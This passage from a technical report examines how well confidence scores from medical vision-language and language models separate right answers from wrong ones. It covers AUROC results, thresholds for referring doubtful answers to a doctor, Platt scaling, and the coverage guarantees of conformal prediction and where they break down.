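| Qwen3-VL-8B | Agreement | 0.400 | 0.098 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| InternVL3-8B | Agreement | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Agreement | 0.256 | 0.082 | 0.706 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stated | 0.363 | 0.095 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | Stated | 0.352 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Stated | 0.539 | 0.104 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

Across all eight models, the image signal raised the AUROC on open-ended questions by an average of 0.073. Stated confidence gained partly because it is a weak score and the image signal is a better one. Semantic entropy alone reached 0.751 for InternVL3-8B and 0.723 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, slightly more than stated confidence and the image signal together. With Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the combination clearly beat semantic entropy, at 0.666.

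Just 10 to 25 marked answers gave most of the correction's benefit, and the results levelled off after about 100 to 200. That is encouraging for a hospital, though correcting each question type separately would require a sample that size for every type.

None of these scores was a token probability. The argument about order is mathematical and applies to any score, but the size of the improvement might differ. On closed questions, the image signal gave inconsistent results. Replacing it with the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" raised the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. The open-ended answers were also short, averaging about seven tokens, and many questions asked only for the type of scan or the organ shown, so a full diagnosis with a treatment plan would be a harder test.

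### Referring doubtful answers to a doctor

A hospital may not need an exact probability if it only wants to decide which answers a doctor should check. It can set a threshold, accept the answers that score above it and refer the rest.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them right, and a threshold on its confidence score accepts 70% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Of the 525 accepted answers, 175 are wrong, or one in three. A doctor has to check the other 475, which include 325 of the 500 errors. If the score took only two values, one on each side of the threshold, its AUROC would be 0.675, which is within the usual range for free-text medical answers.

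The same threshold gives very different results when the model is right more or less often.

| Right answers per 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted in all | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 630 | 35 | 665 | 5% |
| 500 | 350 | 175 | 525 | 33% |
| 200 | 140 | 280 | 420 | 67% |

In the last row, two of every three accepted answers are wrong, although the threshold still accepts 70% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Odds make the reason clear:

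$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among accepted answers} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among all answers} \times \frac{0.70}{0.35}$$

Passing the threshold doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 1:1 to 2:1 in the middle row and from 1:4 to 1:2 in the last. To get the share of wrong answers down to 5% when half the answers are right, passing would have to multiply the odds by 19. When only 20% are right, it would have to multiply them by 76. (On exam questions, GPT-4o's best letter threshold multiplied them by about six.)

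Platt scaling can't improve this trade-off, because accepting answers with a corrected score above 0.62 is the same as accepting answers with an original score above 0.95. It does help a hospital choose the threshold, since about 62% of answers with a corrected score of 0.62 should be right, while the original scores can't be read as probabilities in this way. But this reading also depends on how often the model is right. If accuracy drops from 50% to 20%, and right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, a corrected probability of 0.67 should become 0.33. Subtracting 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) from $d$ would fix this, but the hospital would have to mark new answers to learn that accuracy had dropped.

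Even the direction of the error can change with the type of text. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models extracting facts from medical texts were underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports. A correction learned from the drug labels would worsen the scores for the radiology reports.

### Confidence scores are weakest where models are weakest

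The table was based on the assumption that the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones equally well everywhere. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*. They tested eight confidence measures on 12 models with 1,680 questions, 210 for each of eight types of medical image. They used only fixed-option questions, with two to five options each.

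The probability of the answer letter was among the best measures for separating right answers from wrong ones in 11 of the 12 models. In Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, it had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.663 for the average over all tokens in the reply and 0.658 for semantic entropy. But the letter's probability was often badly calibrated.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best on MRI scans, answering 69% correctly, and the confidence measures also worked best on those images. On endoscopy and histopathology images (tissue under a microscope), it answered only 34% and 32% correctly. No measure had an AUROC much above 0.60 on either type, and calibration errors were around 0.40. Confidence measures also commonly worked better in other models on the image types where the model was more accurate, but this was not universal. In Molmo-7B, the letter's probability tended to work better where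 the model was less accurate.

If the scores become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the model's accuracy falls, the last row of the referral table is too optimistic. Suppose the model is right on 20% of 1,000 questions, and the threshold accepts only 60% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. It would then accept 120 right answers and 360 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

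Fazla and colleagues also replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but the models' uncertainty rarely rose to match. The expected calibration error for the letter's probability rose by 0.12 to 0.39. Some of the lost accuracy may come from a bias against choosing "none", which wouldn't matter in free text. Still, a threshold would have caught few of these new errors, because the models were about as confident as before.

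The original scores partly predicted which right answers would become wrong when the options changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the original letter probability predicted this with an AUROC of 0.798 when the researchers added the "none" option and kept the right one, and 0.648 when they removed the right option.

### Sets of diagnoses with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past cases differently. It gives the doctor a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The usual version has three steps:

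1. For each of $n$ past cases with a known diagnosis, calculate how badly the right diagnosis fitted the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Sort these values and find the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose value is no larger than this.

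With 99 past cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest value. If this is 0.92, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08. If the model gives the breathless patient probabilities of 0.70 for embolism, 0.20 for pneumonia and 0.06 for a heart attack, the set contains embolism and pneumonia. For a patient whose probability is spread over five diagnoses, the set might contain all five.

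The guarantee is that the set contains the right diagnosis with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$P\bigl(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This holds for any model and any score, however poor, though a poor score will produce large sets. It requires the past and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* explains that recordings of the same person's cough resemble one another, so treating them as separate cases breaks this condition and makes the calibration sample look larger than it is. Several notes about one patient would cause the same problem. Moving the model from an MRI clinic to an endoscopy clinic would also break the condition.

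The 90% is also an average over patients. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and the sets include the correct diagnosis for 855 of them, the sets can reach 90% overall by including it for only 45 of the 100 patients with rare diseases. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) calls it a misconception that conformal prediction gives an individual patient's uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions. A hospital can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but it then has fewer past cases to calibrate on in each group.

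The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, but a hospital has only one. With 99 past cases and a 90% target, the true coverage of the resulting cutoff will usually lie between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) concludes that the guarantee is mathematically valid but that its practical relevance depends heavily on sample size.

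A prediction set isn't necessarily useful just because it reliably includes the correct answer. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested image classifiers, not language models, and found that their prediction sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### From a fixed list to free text

Conformal prediction suits tasks with a fixed list of answers. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* used it to give human coders a set of possible diagnosis codes instead of one. *Statistical Guarantees of Correctness Coverage for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, 2025) applied it to medical exam questions, replacing token probabilities with how often a model chose each option.

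Because a free-text question has no list of options to check, most methods sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and keep the groups that pass a calibrated cutoff. In the earlier example of ten answers, six were embolism, three pneumonia and one a heart attack. A cutoff of two answers would give a set containing embolism and pneumonia.

A set of sampled answers can only contain what the model has written, so if the model never names the right diagnosis for 15% of patients, the set can include it for at most 85%. This is a real possibility in medicine, where models can repeat the same error across samples. Ashby and colleagues review methods that handle this problem in different ways. TRON sets one limit on the risk that no sampled answer is right and another on the risk that the cutoff then removes the right ones. If both limits are 5%, the total risk is at most 9.75%.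 Conformal language modelling tunes its rule for when to stop sampling, and returns no answer if no rule meets the target.

For long answers, similar methods score each claim and delete those below a cutoff, so that the remaining claims are all correct in a chosen proportion of answers. A suitable cutoff would remove the tenfold enoxaparin dose and keep the diagnosis. But deleting nearly every claim can also meet the target. In one radiology report study covered by the review, the strictest setting left 4.3% of the claims.

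These filters also require exchangeable cases. In simulations with long answers to medical questions, the basic filter missed its 90% target by 7 to 9 percentage points when the kind of question changed gradually or suddenly. A method that adjusted to the change met the target but kept about 72% of the claims, compared with 91% for the basic filter.

### Conformal methods with and without token probabilities

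The 2026 review by Ashby and colleagues covers 106 studies of language models in all fields, and many of the studies used trivia or school mathematics. The medical website Omnicuris (2026), however, presents it as a review of AI in healthcare.

Ashby and colleagues found that methods using only the model's answers did better than those using token probabilities or other internal signals, the opposite of what they expected. The answer-only methods came closer to their coverage targets on average, fell short of them less and produced smaller sets, though they overshot slightly more. The researchers say the gap was larger in open-ended generation.

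Their main explanation is that token probabilities are miscalibrated, but this can't be the whole reason. Conformal prediction gives the same sets after any strictly increasing change to the scores, so inflated probabilities do no harm if their order is preserved. Larger sets must come from ranking wrong answers above right ones, a failure of discrimination. Poor scores also can't explain why some methods fell short of their targets, because the guarantee holds for any score if the cases are exchangeable. More likely causes are a shift between past and new cases, small samples, and right answers that the model never wrote.

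The comparison is also indirect. It pools results from studies with different models, sampling settings and calibration samples, and about 60% of the tasks had fixed options. It therefore provides little evidence about free-text diagnosis.

Some results favor token probabilities. COPU, which samples candidate answers and multiplies the token probabilities of each, produced the smallest sets in the review on TriviaQA with a 90% target. *TECP* (2025) used the token entropy of sampled answers on TriviaQA and CoQA, and outperformed earlier methods based on agreement between answers. Both question sets have mostly short answers, for which differences in length and wording distort token probabilities the least.
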